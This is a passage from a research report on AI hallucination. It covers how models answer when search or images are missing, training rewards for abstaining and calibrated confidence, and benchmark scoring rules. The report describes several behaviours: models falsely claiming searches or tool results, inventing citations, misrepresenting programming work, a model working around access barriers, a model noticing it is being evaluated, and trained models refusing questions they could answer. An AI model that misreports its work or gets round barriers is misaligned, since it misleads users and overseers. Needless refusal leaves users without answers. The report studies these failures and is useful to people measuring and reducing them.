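The broken-browser result hardly changed, but when images were missing and the output rules were strict, GPT-5.2's rate was about as high as o3's had been. OpenAI's explanation is that a model told to output only an integer cannot say the image is missing without breaking the rule, and that GPT-5.2 gave more priority to following it.

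That explains the rate under strict prompts better than the rate under lenient ones, which still rose by 20 points. OpenAI describes the output rules as only part of the reason. GPT-5.1 had almost the same rate under both kinds of prompt, so strict rules do not always make a model invent an answer.

The conflict matters to software developers, who often require answers in a fixed format so that another program can read them. If the format has a field for a date but none for a failed search, a model cannot report the failure without breaking the format. Adding a field for failed searches would remove the conflict, but the model might still not use it.

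OpenAI considered some of the rise on programming tasks harmless. When a request did not match the existing code, GPT-5.2 tended to write the whole program from scratch, which is an attempt at the task rather than a false claim to have finished it.

### How often this happens in ordinary use

To estimate how often models deceive users in practice, OpenAI ran an automated monitor over the chains of thought from a large sample of conversations representative of real use. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. On a separate set of labeled conversations, 81% of the responses it flagged were deceptive, and it flagged 84% of all the deceptive responses. If it performed equally well on the representative sample, false alarms and missed cases would nearly cancel out, and the true rates would be about 4.6% and 2.0%.

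Those rates include many kinds of deception, some of them minor. In one category, gpt-5-thinking did worse than o3 because it more often omitted citations that its instructions required. In many of these cases, there were no relevant sources to cite.

OpenAI later reported rates of 7.7% for GPT-5.1 and 1.6% for GPT-5.2, in categories that included lying about which tools the model had run or what they had returned, fabricating citations, and claiming to be working in the background. GPT-5.2 did much better than GPT-5.1 in ordinary use but worse with missing images. The special tests show what a model does in a particular situation, while the overall rate also depends on how often that situation arises.

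By March 2026, OpenAI was making these estimates before release by rewriting replies to past conversations, as it later did for GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists, among other behaviors, using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations, which OpenAI had previously seen in GPT-5.1. This behavior would not show up in a log that records only whether a model used a tool, so a checker also needs to see what the model used it for.

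*GPT 5.5*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that GPT-5.5 became much less likely to fabricate tool results or present partial answers as complete, but more likely to give overconfident answers. A developer can evidently reduce false reports about tools without making a model more cautious about facts.

### The broken-search test for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI published a simpler test of GPT-6 Astra. The model received a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool was unavailable. It failed if its final message did not acknowledge that the tool was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was ten times Astra's. In a related programming test, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra did.

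OpenAI later ran a slightly updated version of the test on two cheaper GPT-6 models, and both failed less often than their GPT-5.6 predecessors. GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol, while GPT-5.6 Luna failed nearly three times as often as GPT-6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model in the family.

A ratio does not show how often a model fails. Ten times as many failures could mean 50% compared with 5%, or 1% compared with 0.1%. The result also isn't comparable with the earlier series, from o3's 61% to GPT-5.2's 9.1%, because the earlier test counted deceptive responses and the new one counts failures to mention the missing tool.

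GPT-5.6 Sol may also be a weak baseline. OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in programming tasks. In a separate test of access errors and other barriers, Sol looked for a way around them in 64% of runs at maximum effort, compared with 19% for Astra. If Sol was unusually likely to push ahead with tasks, part of the tenfold difference may reflect a return to more typical behavior.

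It is also unclear whether Astra recognized the test. In simulated programming work, its chain of thought showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The missing search tool might itself suggest a test, and a model that suspects one may report the missing tool more carefully than it would to a user. On the other hand, OpenAI ran the test without the standard instructions its products use to discourage deception, so users of those products might see fewer failures than the test found.

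One advantage of the new broken-search test over monitoring chains of thought is that it requires only the final message, because the tester already knows that the tool was unavailable. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehavior, which makes monitoring it less dependable.

### Why ordinary question sets miss these errors

Detecting a false report of a search takes different evidence from detecting a wrong fact. The answer "The county's website says 1987" can give the right year even if the model never retrieved it from the website, and only a log of tool calls would show that.

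SimpleQA and similar tests check only the year, so they would mark that response correct. They also don't usually include broken tools. A model tested without search can misreport a search only by inventing one, and when search is included, the tester normally wants it to work. Testers who discard and repeat runs with tool errors also remove the cases in which a false report is most likely.

Tests such as SimpleQA can miss large differences in how models respond when a tool fails. The SimpleQA error rates of o3 and gpt-5-thinking without web access differed by only 6 points, but their rates of deceptive responses with a broken browser differed by 50 points.

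A model that falsely claims to have searched for a fact can do more harm than one that states the same fact from memory, because the claim gives the user a reason not to check. Asking the model whether it searched is a poor safeguard, as Transluce's conversations with o3 showed. A search log kept by the product's software is better evidence, if it includes failed searches as well as successful ones.

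## Training models to abstain and to stay with the evidence

A developer can make a model guess less by changing what its training rewards. In experiments on open models from 2025 and 2026, rewarding abstentions more than errors cut the share of wrong answers by about a quarter to four fifths. The models also gave fewer right answers, because they declined some questions they could have answered.

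Other rewards encourage a model to state its confidence honestly, reason from true facts, or cite pages that support what it writes. Nearly all of these methods reinforce attempts that score above their group's average, and they differ mainly in how they score attempts.

### A middle score for "I don't know"

Unlike an outcome reward, the TruthRL method scores an abstention above an error:

right answer = 1, abstention = 0, wrong answer = −1

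With these scores, guessing pays only when the model is more than 50% sure.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions. They tested the models on CRAG and three other question sets, including HotpotQA, with and without retrieved documents. For comparison, they trained other versions with an outcome reward. The table gives averages across the four sets before training and after training with either the outcome reward or TruthRL.

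| Model | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, no documents | 32% → 37% → 31% | 53% → 63% → 21% |
| Llama, with documents | 38% → 52% → 44% | 54% → 48% → 19% |
| Qwen, no documents | 23% → 29% → 19% | 61% → 71% → 13% |
| Qwen, with documents | 39% → 48% → 38% | 47% → 50% → 15% |

The outcome reward almost eliminated abstentions. Without documents, it raised the share of wrong answers by 9 or 10 percentage points, even though the models got more questions right. This is more direct evidence than the hallucination-tax experiment that outcome rewards encourage guessing about facts, because that experiment trained models on mathematics.

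TruthRL also lowered error rates when the models had documents to read and on the three question sets not used in training. It helped to some extent in mathematics too. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and right answers rose from 83.0% to 84.6%. The result does not seem to depend on the grader, since three different grading models gave similar error rates on CRAG.

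*TIAR* (2026) objects that TruthRL fixes the threshold for abstaining at 50%, however hard the questions are. It proposes an abstention reward that falls from 1, when every attempt at a question fails, to −1, when every attempt succeeds. But when half the attempts succeed, this reward and the expected score of an attempt are both 0, so the threshold stays at 50%. The change only strengthens the incentive to abstain below that threshold and to answer above it.

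### Rewarding honest confidence

A model could also answer every question and state how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version of this training RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The reward is

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 1.

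Take the one-in-three guess about Harlan Voss again, with 1987 as the model's answer.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 33% | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.21 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | −0.33 |

The honest figure, 33%, earns the most. This holds for any chance p of being right, because the expected reward simplifies to

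p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when the stated confidence q equals p. That leaves p², which is highest for the likeliest answer, so the model gains nothing by choosing a worse one. The first and last rows of the table also match TruthRL's scores. An answer given with no confidence scores 0, like an abstention, and one given with full confidence scores 1 if correct and −1 if wrong.

Some penalties for miscalibration can make a model better off giving a wrong answer on purpose. If a logarithmic penalty replaces the squared gap, a guess with a one-in-three chance of being right, stated with that confidence, has an expected reward of about −0.30, while an answer the model knows is wrong, stated with 0% confidence, earns 0.

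Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions with supporting paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both paragraphs needed for the answer, much as a search might miss a page. The expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.37 with an outcome reward and 0.03 with RLCR. Accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0% with the outcome reward and 62.1% with RLCR.

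The improvement only partly carried over to other subjects. On six other datasets, including SimpleQA and TriviaQA, the calibration error was 0.21 with RLCR and 0.46 with the outcome reward. An error of 0.21 is still large, and Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the model could be highly confident in several contradictory answers to the same question.

The reward mattered more than a prompt to think about uncertainty. For the model trained with the outcome reward, such a prompt lowered the calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip its analysis of uncertainty, its error was still only 0.09.

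RLCR does not by itself reduce wrong answers. The trained model still got 38% of the HotpotQA questions wrong, so the benefit depends on someone using the model's stated confidence, for example by hiding answers whose confidence is below a chosen level.

### Checking facts inside the reasoning

Li and Ng's method for penalizing false reasoning steps, called FSPO, adds a score for each of the N sentences in the chain of thought:

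reward = answer score + (sum of sentence scores) / N

The answer scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. A sentence scores 1 if the supplied Wikipedia passages support it, −1 if they contradict it, and 0 otherwise, so remarks such as "Wait" carry no penalty.

FSPO then adjusts the update for individual sentences. Suppose an attempt gives the wrong year for Voss and scores 0.8 below the group's average. Training would normally make every sentence in it less likely. But if one sentence correctly states that Voss won the 1986 election, FSPO reverses the sign of the update for that sentence, making it more likely.

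Li and Ng used 2,000 questions with Wikipedia passages and 8,000 mathematics problems. The table gives the share of truthful or correct answers before and after training.

| Starting model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.2% → 58.4% | 48.0% → 83.0% | 39.5% → 52.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7% → 54.0% | 38.4% → 64.7% | 32.0% → 50.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4% → 41.1% | 36.7% → 67.1% | 12.2% → 42.0% |

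The gains carried over to TruthfulQA and HalluQA, whose questions are unlike those in the training set. But the "before" figures come from models without any of this training, so part of each gain may come from ordinary practice at answering. On HaluEval, all three models started below chance, so some of the improvement may come from better formatting.

Li and Ng did not measure abstention or test the models with search. The method also needs reliable passages for every factual training question. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* notes that most methods of this kind depend on outside knowledge. Accuracy on HaluEval stopped improving beyond 2,000 factual training questions.

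### Accurate long answers that still answer the question

If training rewards only the share of true claims in a long answer, a model can raise its score by writing less. An answer with one true claim and no false ones scores 100%, while a far more informative answer with 45 true claims and 5 false ones scores 90%.

Chen and colleagues designed their three-part reward to prevent this:

F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

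Here T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number that a web search supports. B is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ are weights that the researchers choose.

An answer with nine claims, all true, scores 0.90 on the first term, and a longer answer with 45 true claims out of 50 scores 0.88. With λ at 0.1, the second term adds 0.23 to the short answer's score and 0.38 to the long one's, so the long answer scores higher overall. With λ at 0.01, the short answer scores very slightly higher.

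The third term discourages padding like the immigration-law answer about Leon Wildes, because a judge is unlikely to rate an answer full of true but irrelevant claims above a direct one.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 7,000 machine-written prompts, 3,000 for fine-tuning and 4,000 for reinforcement learning. They tested several combinations of the three terms on six sets of questions. GPT-4o judged how often each model's answers were better than the original model's.

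| Reward | True claims per answer | False or unsupported claims | Share of claims supported | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.5 | 22.1 | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Accuracy only | 30.0 | 10.1 | 69.7% | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail (λ = 0.01) | 38.3 | 10.5 | 74.5% | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 29.0 | 10.8 | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 32.8 | 12.8 | 67.1% | 51.8% |
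| All three (λ = 0.1) | 44.2 | 17.0 | 67.0% | 45.7% |

In this comparison, rewarding accuracy alone increased the number of true claims rather than producing short, empty answers, but relevance was a problem. The model whose hallucination rate fell by 23.1 points used only the accuracy and relevance terms. The detail term is better seen as a way to get longer answers, with more false claims as a result.

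The improvement extended to all six question sets, but error rates were still high. In biographies, only 47% of claims were supported, up from 26%. No human checked the results, and the researchers left training with search for future work.

By contrast, *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) penalizes excessive length. It also prepares a checklist of facts for each question before training and rewards general quality. The length penalty could make the problem of short answers worse, so the method relies more on its other rewards to keep answers informative.

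### Search agents that can give up

Ordinary training can make a search agent less likely to abstain. *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a version that other researchers had trained for search with an outcome reward. On 80 questions, accuracy rose from 41% to 51%, but the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 19% to under 4%.

Even a small reward for abstaining can lead an agent to abstain on almost every question. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tried a fixed reward of 0.05 for abstaining, compared with 1 for a right answer. An agent trained from scratch with this reward abstained on 99.9% of questions.

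In theory, such a small reward should favor abstaining only when the chance of a right answer is below 5%. The likely reason it has a larger effect is that this training divides each score's distance from the group's average by the spread of scores in the group. If one of eight attempts abstains and the other seven are wrong, the abstention is about 2.6 standard deviations above average, whether it earned 0.05 or 1. An inexperienced agent often fails every attempt at a question, so training often pushes it strongly towards abstaining. Bottman and Oblomkov also found that this division changes the point at which a model stops trying.

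BAPO gives a reward of 0.5 for abstaining, but only if none of the agent's attempts at that question is right. Early in training, it suspends this reward so that the agent first learns to search, unless abstentions fall below 5%. Later, it withholds the reward on questions where the agent's answers still vary widely, which suggests that the agent is still exploring.

The method in *To Answer or to Abstain*, called AWA-RL, instead sets a separate abstention reward for each question. It first measures how often an ordinary search agent gets the question right, p, and then pays

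1 − p^γ

for abstaining. At the researchers' preferred setting of γ = 0.2, abstaining earns about 0.45 on a question the agent gets right 5% of the time, but only 0.13 on one it gets right half the time. An attempt pays on average once its chance of success is above about 25%. The training also lowers the reward if the agent abstains more often than expected, and raises it if the agent abstains less often.

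BAPO and AWA-RL each trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning on 5,000 questions. Across four test sets, BAPO cut wrong answers from about 48% with an outcome reward to 36%. Across three sets, AWA-RL cut them from 44% to 28% in an agent that had first learned to search from a stronger model's examples. Abstention training can still help, then, when search is available. But these agents searched only Wikipedia, which has far fewer misleading pages than the open web.

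### Rewarding citations that support the answer

An agent can earn an outcome reward by finding the right answer, even if it cites almost no evidence. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, also reward the agent for its evidence. A language model first splits each training question into separate facts. For example, if a question asks when the winner of Dunmore County's 1986 election for clerk took office, the agent has to establish who won and when that person started.

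A judge model checks that the answer names the people or things involved, that the cited pages support each fact, and that the supported facts connect to the final answer. The reward is

0.7c + 0.3cs

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s is the share of facts that pass all the checks, relative to the best attempt in the group. A right answer without evidence earns 0.7, and a wrong answer earns nothing however well the agent cites it.

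The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters on 2,234 questions. They compared the larger model's evidence on a subset of BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research questions, using only questions that every version had answered correctly. These questions had an average of 10.1 facts to establish.

| Training of the 30-billion-parameter model | Pages cited | Facts the cited pages support |
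|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| Then outcome reward | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Then outcome and citation reward | 4.3 | 6.6 |

The outcome reward made the evidence worse, and the citation reward more than reversed the decline, though about a third of the facts still lacked support. When the agents were allowed longer searches than in training, accuracy on the full BrowseComp benchmark was 20.5% with fine-tuning only, 18.9% after the outcome reward and 24.8% with the citation reward.

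The citation reward applied only to right answers. Extending it to wrong answers lowered the smaller model's BrowseComp accuracy from 17.5% to 13.3%, because training then sometimes reinforced well-cited mistakes.

The judge agreed with human checkers on 95% of 164 decisions about whether a fact was supported. However, it compares each fact with all the cited pages together, so an answer can pass even if the link beside a claim leads to the wrong page. The reward also gives an abstention the same score as an error, so training encourages an agent to gather evidence but not to admit when it finds none.

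The citation gains may carry over to open-ended reports. On a test of research reports, the larger model scored 42.0 with the citation reward, compared with 39.3 with the outcome reward. That test measures qualities such as insight and readability, so it does not show whether the reports contained fewer unsupported claims.

*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training agents that write research reports, bases 60% of its citation reward on whether the source supports the statement and 40% on format. Its instructions let the judge rate a statement "fully supported" if the source supports most of it. An agent could therefore earn a high reward for a sentence that contains an unsupported detail, which *HalluHard* counts as a hallucination.

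### Refusing questions the model could have answered

The main drawback of abstention training is that models no longer answer some questions they would have gotten right. The table compares models trained to abstain with otherwise similar models trained with an outcome reward. The figures are in percentage points of all questions, calculated from the published results.

| Training | Right answers lost | Wrong answers avoided |
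|---|---|---|
| TruthRL, Llama, no documents | 5.7 | 42.8 |
| TruthRL, Llama, with documents | 7.8 | 28.9 |
| TruthRL, Qwen, no documents | 10.0 | 57.7 |
| TruthRL, Qwen, with documents | 10.3 | 35.5 |
| BAPO | 1.1 | 12.4 |
| AWA-RL | 2.3 | 15.7 |
| Fixed abstention reward of 0.2 | 6.4 | 16.3 |

Only the last two rows of the table can be compared directly, because they come from the same experiment, while the test sets differ elsewhere. In that experiment, adjusting the reward to each question avoided nearly as many errors as the fixed reward and lost about a third as many right answers. In every row, losing those right answers to avoid errors is worthwhile for someone who considers a wrong answer at least 0.4 times as harmful as a right answer is helpful.

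As the reward for abstaining rises, a model loses more right answers for each wrong answer it avoids. In a test of TruthRL on CRAG, raising that reward from −0.5 to 0 cut wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by 1.1. Raising it again, to 0.5, cut wrong answers by another 3.6 points and right answers by another 6.1.

Poorly targeted training can make a model abstain on questions outside its training subject that it could previously answer. Wei and colleagues also tested R-Tuning, which fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know" to questions it failed in all of 256 attempts. After this training, the model abstained on 91.3% of the math problems in GSM8K, and the share it got right fell from 83.0% to 2.4%.

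To check whether BAPO's refusals were reasonable, Liu and colleagues gave the same questions to the agent trained with an outcome reward. Given five attempts at each question, that agent failed about 77% of those the 7-billion-parameter BAPO agent had refused. It could probably have answered the other 23%, though often not on the first attempt.

The order of training also affects how much accuracy is lost. Bottman and Oblomkov studied a model that receives a reward of r for a right answer and b for "I don't know". In their account, the model keeps attempting questions if p × r is greater than b, where p is its success rate when it tries. Practice can raise p, but only if the model keeps trying, so they recommend starting with a high reward for right answers and reducing it once the model has improved. They tested this schedule on logic problems, not on abstention, but BAPO's delayed reward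 works on the same principle.

The AWA-RL paper warns that an agent trained to abstain where it usually fails could disproportionately refuse questions about minority cultures or in less common languages, but it does not measure whether this happens.

A refusal is more useful if it tells the user what is missing. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to abstain and then explain what it would need to know. Other methods reduce wasted computation. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* found that models often keep reasoning after they have identified the missing information. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) lets a model abstain at any point in its reasoning, and a fixed reward controls how often it abstains.

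### What developers disclose

Developers disclose much less about the training of their own products. OpenAI says it rewarded gpt-5-thinking for admitting that it could not complete impossible tasks, and that it trained its GPT-5 models to hallucinate less when answering without browsing. It explains the aims and the kinds of task, but not the size of the rewards or how much of the training used them.

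The SimpleQA results for o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini look like the effect of a reward that favors abstaining over guessing. The newer model's share of right answers was 2 points lower and its share of wrong answers 49 points lower, a better ratio than in any of the experiments above. But o4-mini gave many wrong answers and few right ones, which left more room to reduce errors than to lose right answers. The two models also differ in other ways, so we cannot tell from the scores which change in training was responsible.

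Researchers at Meta, Alibaba, Meituan and Zhipu AI helped develop several of the methods above. Their experiments used open models with at most 30 billion parameters and are not evidence that the companies train their commercial models the same way.

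## Changing how tests are scored

A model that abstains more often usually gives fewer right answers, so it scores lower on any test that counts only right answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that, until the leading tests change, developers will therefore keep releasing models that guess. They propose telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer. In their experiment, a simple method for reducing guesses lowered four leading models' accuracy under ordinary scoring but improved all four models' scores when the prompt stated the penalty.

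### Why accuracy scores favor guessing

Developers use test scores throughout development, including to choose training data and methods. A model version that guesses when unsure scores slightly higher than one that abstains, so developers who choose the higher-scoring version unintentionally favor guessing. OpenAI argues that a few separate hallucination tests can't offset hundreds of tests that reward guesses.

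Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA to show the effect. Without any scoring instructions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5 mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. When both models were told that only right answers earned credit, GPT-5 mini guessed too and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%. GPT-5 mini's lower accuracy in the first test was therefore due to caution rather than a lack of knowledge.

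It is harder to show that accuracy scores determine which models developers release. The paper gives no example of a developer rejecting a careful model for its low accuracy. Three of the paper's four authors are current or former OpenAI employees. OpenAI released GPT-5 mini despite its lower accuracy score, so developers can resist the pressure to favor accuracy.

### The survey of ten benchmarks

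Kalai and colleagues took their ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard each combine several existing tests, and they have three tests in common. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, each use their own test.

| Benchmark | How it scores a response | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | Multiple choice | None |
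| BIG-Bench Hard | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| MATH (hardest level), Omni-MATH | Match with a reference answer | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Multiple choice or match with a reference answer | None |
| SWE-bench | Whether a software fix passes its tests | None |
| IFEval | Whether the text follows instructions | None |
| WildBench | A language model's rating from 1 to 10 | Partial |

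Even WildBench may favor a guess. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a response that doesn't help the user, but 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as hallucinations.

The survey is good evidence about the most prominent tests, but not about all tests. HELM's full collection contains hundreds of tests, including some in which "unknown" is the right answer. Giving no credit for abstaining also matters less in some of the ten tests surveyed. IFEval, for instance, includes tasks such as writing a long summary without commas, to which "I don't know" would rarely be a sensible response. Jackson and colleagues also point out that an attempt that might fail can be useful in programming, whereas a model should never make up a fact.

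### Telling the model what an error costs

An open-rubric question comes with its scoring rule. For example, the prompt might say that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer, so the model should abstain if it is less than 75% likely to be right. This is equivalent to a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer. If abstaining earns t and s is the score on that scale, the score on the penalty scale is

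(s − t) / (1 − t)

With a threshold t of 0.75, a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −3. Raising the threshold to 0.9 increases the penalty for a wrong answer to 9.

Exams for people have used similar rules. OpenAI cites India's JEE engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT, whose instructions told students how wrong answers would affect their scores.

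Many earlier hallucination tests penalized errors without telling the model, so cautious models scored better if the penalty was high and bold ones if it was low. If the test states the penalty, one model can adapt and do well in both cases. Kalai and colleagues also want test designers to add stated penalties to existing popular tests, because hallucination tests rarely appear on the main leaderboards.

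### Answering twice and comparing

For the main experiment, Kalai and colleagues gave all the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They compared each model's ordinary answers with those it gave under a simple mitigation, in which the model answers twice and checks whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

The table shows the average score per question, first without the mitigation and then with it.

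| Model | No penalty, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule unstated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

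The first two columns together imply that the mitigation reduced GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of all questions to 14%. The remaining errors include cases where the model gave the same wrong answer twice. Accuracy alone, shown in the first column, makes the mitigation look harmful because it fell by 7 points.

The second column shows that a penalty is enough to make the mitigation look good, even if the model isn't told about it. Stating the rule matters most when there is no penalty. In that case, the researchers told the model always to guess and changed the mitigation to pick the better of its two answers, so the small gains in the third column come from that choice rather than from abstaining.

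Stating a penalty of 1 also improved the models' ordinary answers. Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 without the mitigation.

Kalai and colleagues also tested stated penalties of 3 and 9. The mitigation again helped every model. Without it, all four scored below zero, worse than always abstaining, because they were right on less than 75% of the questions they answered at a penalty of 3 and less than 90% at a penalty of 9. Abstentions rose with the penalty in all cases but one, but the models still guessed too often.

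Some of this apparent overconfidence may come from the estimated 3% of SimpleQA questions that are faulty. At a penalty of 9, a grader who wrongly rejects a true answer turns a score of 1 into −9. If a model lost 10 points this way on 3% of the questions, its average would fall by 0.3. At a penalty of 1, the same mistakes would lower it by only 0.06, so test designers who want high penalties need more reliable answer keys.

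### What adoption has achieved

The clearest sign of adoption is in the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis' widely watched ranking of models. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, version 4.0 replaced three tests that the best models had largely mastered. One of the new tests, AA-Omniscience, measured factual recall without guessing.

In June 2026, accuracy on AA-Omniscience made up 8% of the index and avoiding hallucination made up 4%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). By November, Artificial Analysis had raised these weights to 10% and 5%. It scores hallucination avoidance as one minus the test's hallucination rate.

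These weights give developers a reason to reduce guessing. Suppose a model answers 79 of 100 questions correctly and 12 wrongly, and abstains on 9, roughly as Claude Fable 5.2 does. The two parts add about 10.0 points to its index score, but would add 12.9 if it abstained on the 12 questions it got wrong.

The formula can also reward too much caution. The same model's index score would rise slightly even if it gave up 28 right answers to avoid those 12 errors. If it correctly answered one of the questions it had skipped, its index score would fall slightly, because the 12 errors would make up a larger share of the questions it didn't get right. An index that used the net score would not have this problem.

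A model that guesses often can still rank first on the index. bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 took first place in April 2026 with a three-point lead. Its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 86%. At the June weights, reducing that rate to Claude Opus 4.7's 36% would have added only 2 points.

Live in the Future, a commentary site, wrote that the paper by Kalai and colleagues explained why GPT-5.5's hallucination rate was "structurally inevitable". OpenAI rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain. Other companies' models also had much lower rates under the same incentives.

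There is no clear evidence yet that the index has changed how developers train their models. Since the index added AA-Omniscience, hallucination rates have risen in some model families and fallen in others. The lower rate in GPT-6 Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol could have many causes.

Adoption is also partial. The AA-Omniscience prompt doesn't include how much better an abstention scores than a wrong answer, so it isn't a full open rubric. Another 10% of the index comes from HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question test that still gives no credit for abstaining.

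### Who should choose the penalty

The right penalty depends on how someone will use the answer. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's capacity limit. But in the 2025 version of their paper, they say that matching every penalty to real-world harm would be impractical. They argue that grading is objective if the prompt states the penalty, even when the number is arbitrary, and that a test can use several penalties.

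That answers the complaint that a hidden penalty is unfair to models, but anyone who publishes a leaderboard with a single score still has to choose which penalties to count. A one-to-one penalty is a convention, and changing it can reverse a ranking. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Opus 4.7 leads GPT-5.5 by 26 to 20 with a penalty of 1, but GPT-5.5 would lead by about 38 to 36 with a penalty of 0.5.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could use the lower penalty of 0.5. Under the original penalty, a model that abstained on every question would have ranked fourth of the 36 they tested, although no real model abstained on more than 58%. But the lower penalty makes guessing worthwhile whenever an answer has more than a one-in-three chance of being right, so it would reward many guesses that are more likely to be wrong than right. Kalai and colleagues consider the one-to-one penalty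 unsuitable for some uses but arguably better than none.

Publishing the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions avoids the choice, because readers can then apply their own penalty.

### Answers that hedge

A person who is unsure can say "probably 1987" or "sometime in the late 1980s", but most of these tests have no suitable score for such answers. In an example from the AA-Omniscience grading instructions, a model can't identify who proposed a famous thought experiment but suggests two philosophers, one of whom is right. The grader counts this as an abstention, so the model gets no credit for a useful lead. It also wouldn't be penalized if both names were wrong.

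Kalai and colleagues accept this criticism. They call the choice between right, wrong and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy", but think it is better than just right and wrong. They would also like tests to handle hedged language, although stating exact odds can sound unnatural.

One alternative is to score a model's stated confidence, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy isn't enough on its own because it doesn't reward correct answers. Humanity's Last Exam reports this gap, called calibration error, alongside accuracy. A model that got every question wrong with 0% confidence would have a perfect calibration error. Damani and colleagues avoid this problem by using a reward that also gives credit for being right.

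### Learning the rule without becoming reliable

A model might learn to abstain when it sees a scoring rule without getting better at judging what it knows. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models with Kalai and colleagues' wording. A model that follows the rule should abstain more as the required confidence rises.

These models responded much more to how the prompt offered the option to abstain than to the threshold. At a 75% threshold, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points with that instruction and by 5.5 points without it.

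*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) used multiple-choice questions with the correct option removed, so abstaining was always best. It varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.5 to 2 points. Moon reports that an instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty.

Training on stated rules did not fully solve the problem. Moon trained OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, with thresholds of 50% and 90%. At 30%, a threshold not used in training, it answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 50%. At 75%, it answered only 1%, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share to more than 90%. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as it should, but the same added sentence made it answer nearly everything.

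This is strong evidence that a model can abstain often without following the rule. It is weaker evidence about leading commercial models, because Moon tested only open models with at most 32 billion parameters. The four commercial models in the SimpleQA experiment generally abstained more as the penalty rose.

A product's software could apply the threshold instead, by showing an answer only if the model's estimated chance of being right is high enough. Raising the threshold would then never make the product answer more often, but the estimates have to be accurate. When Moon calibrated the estimates on TriviaQA and applied them to questions about more obscure subjects, the system scored worse at a 75% threshold than one that always abstained.

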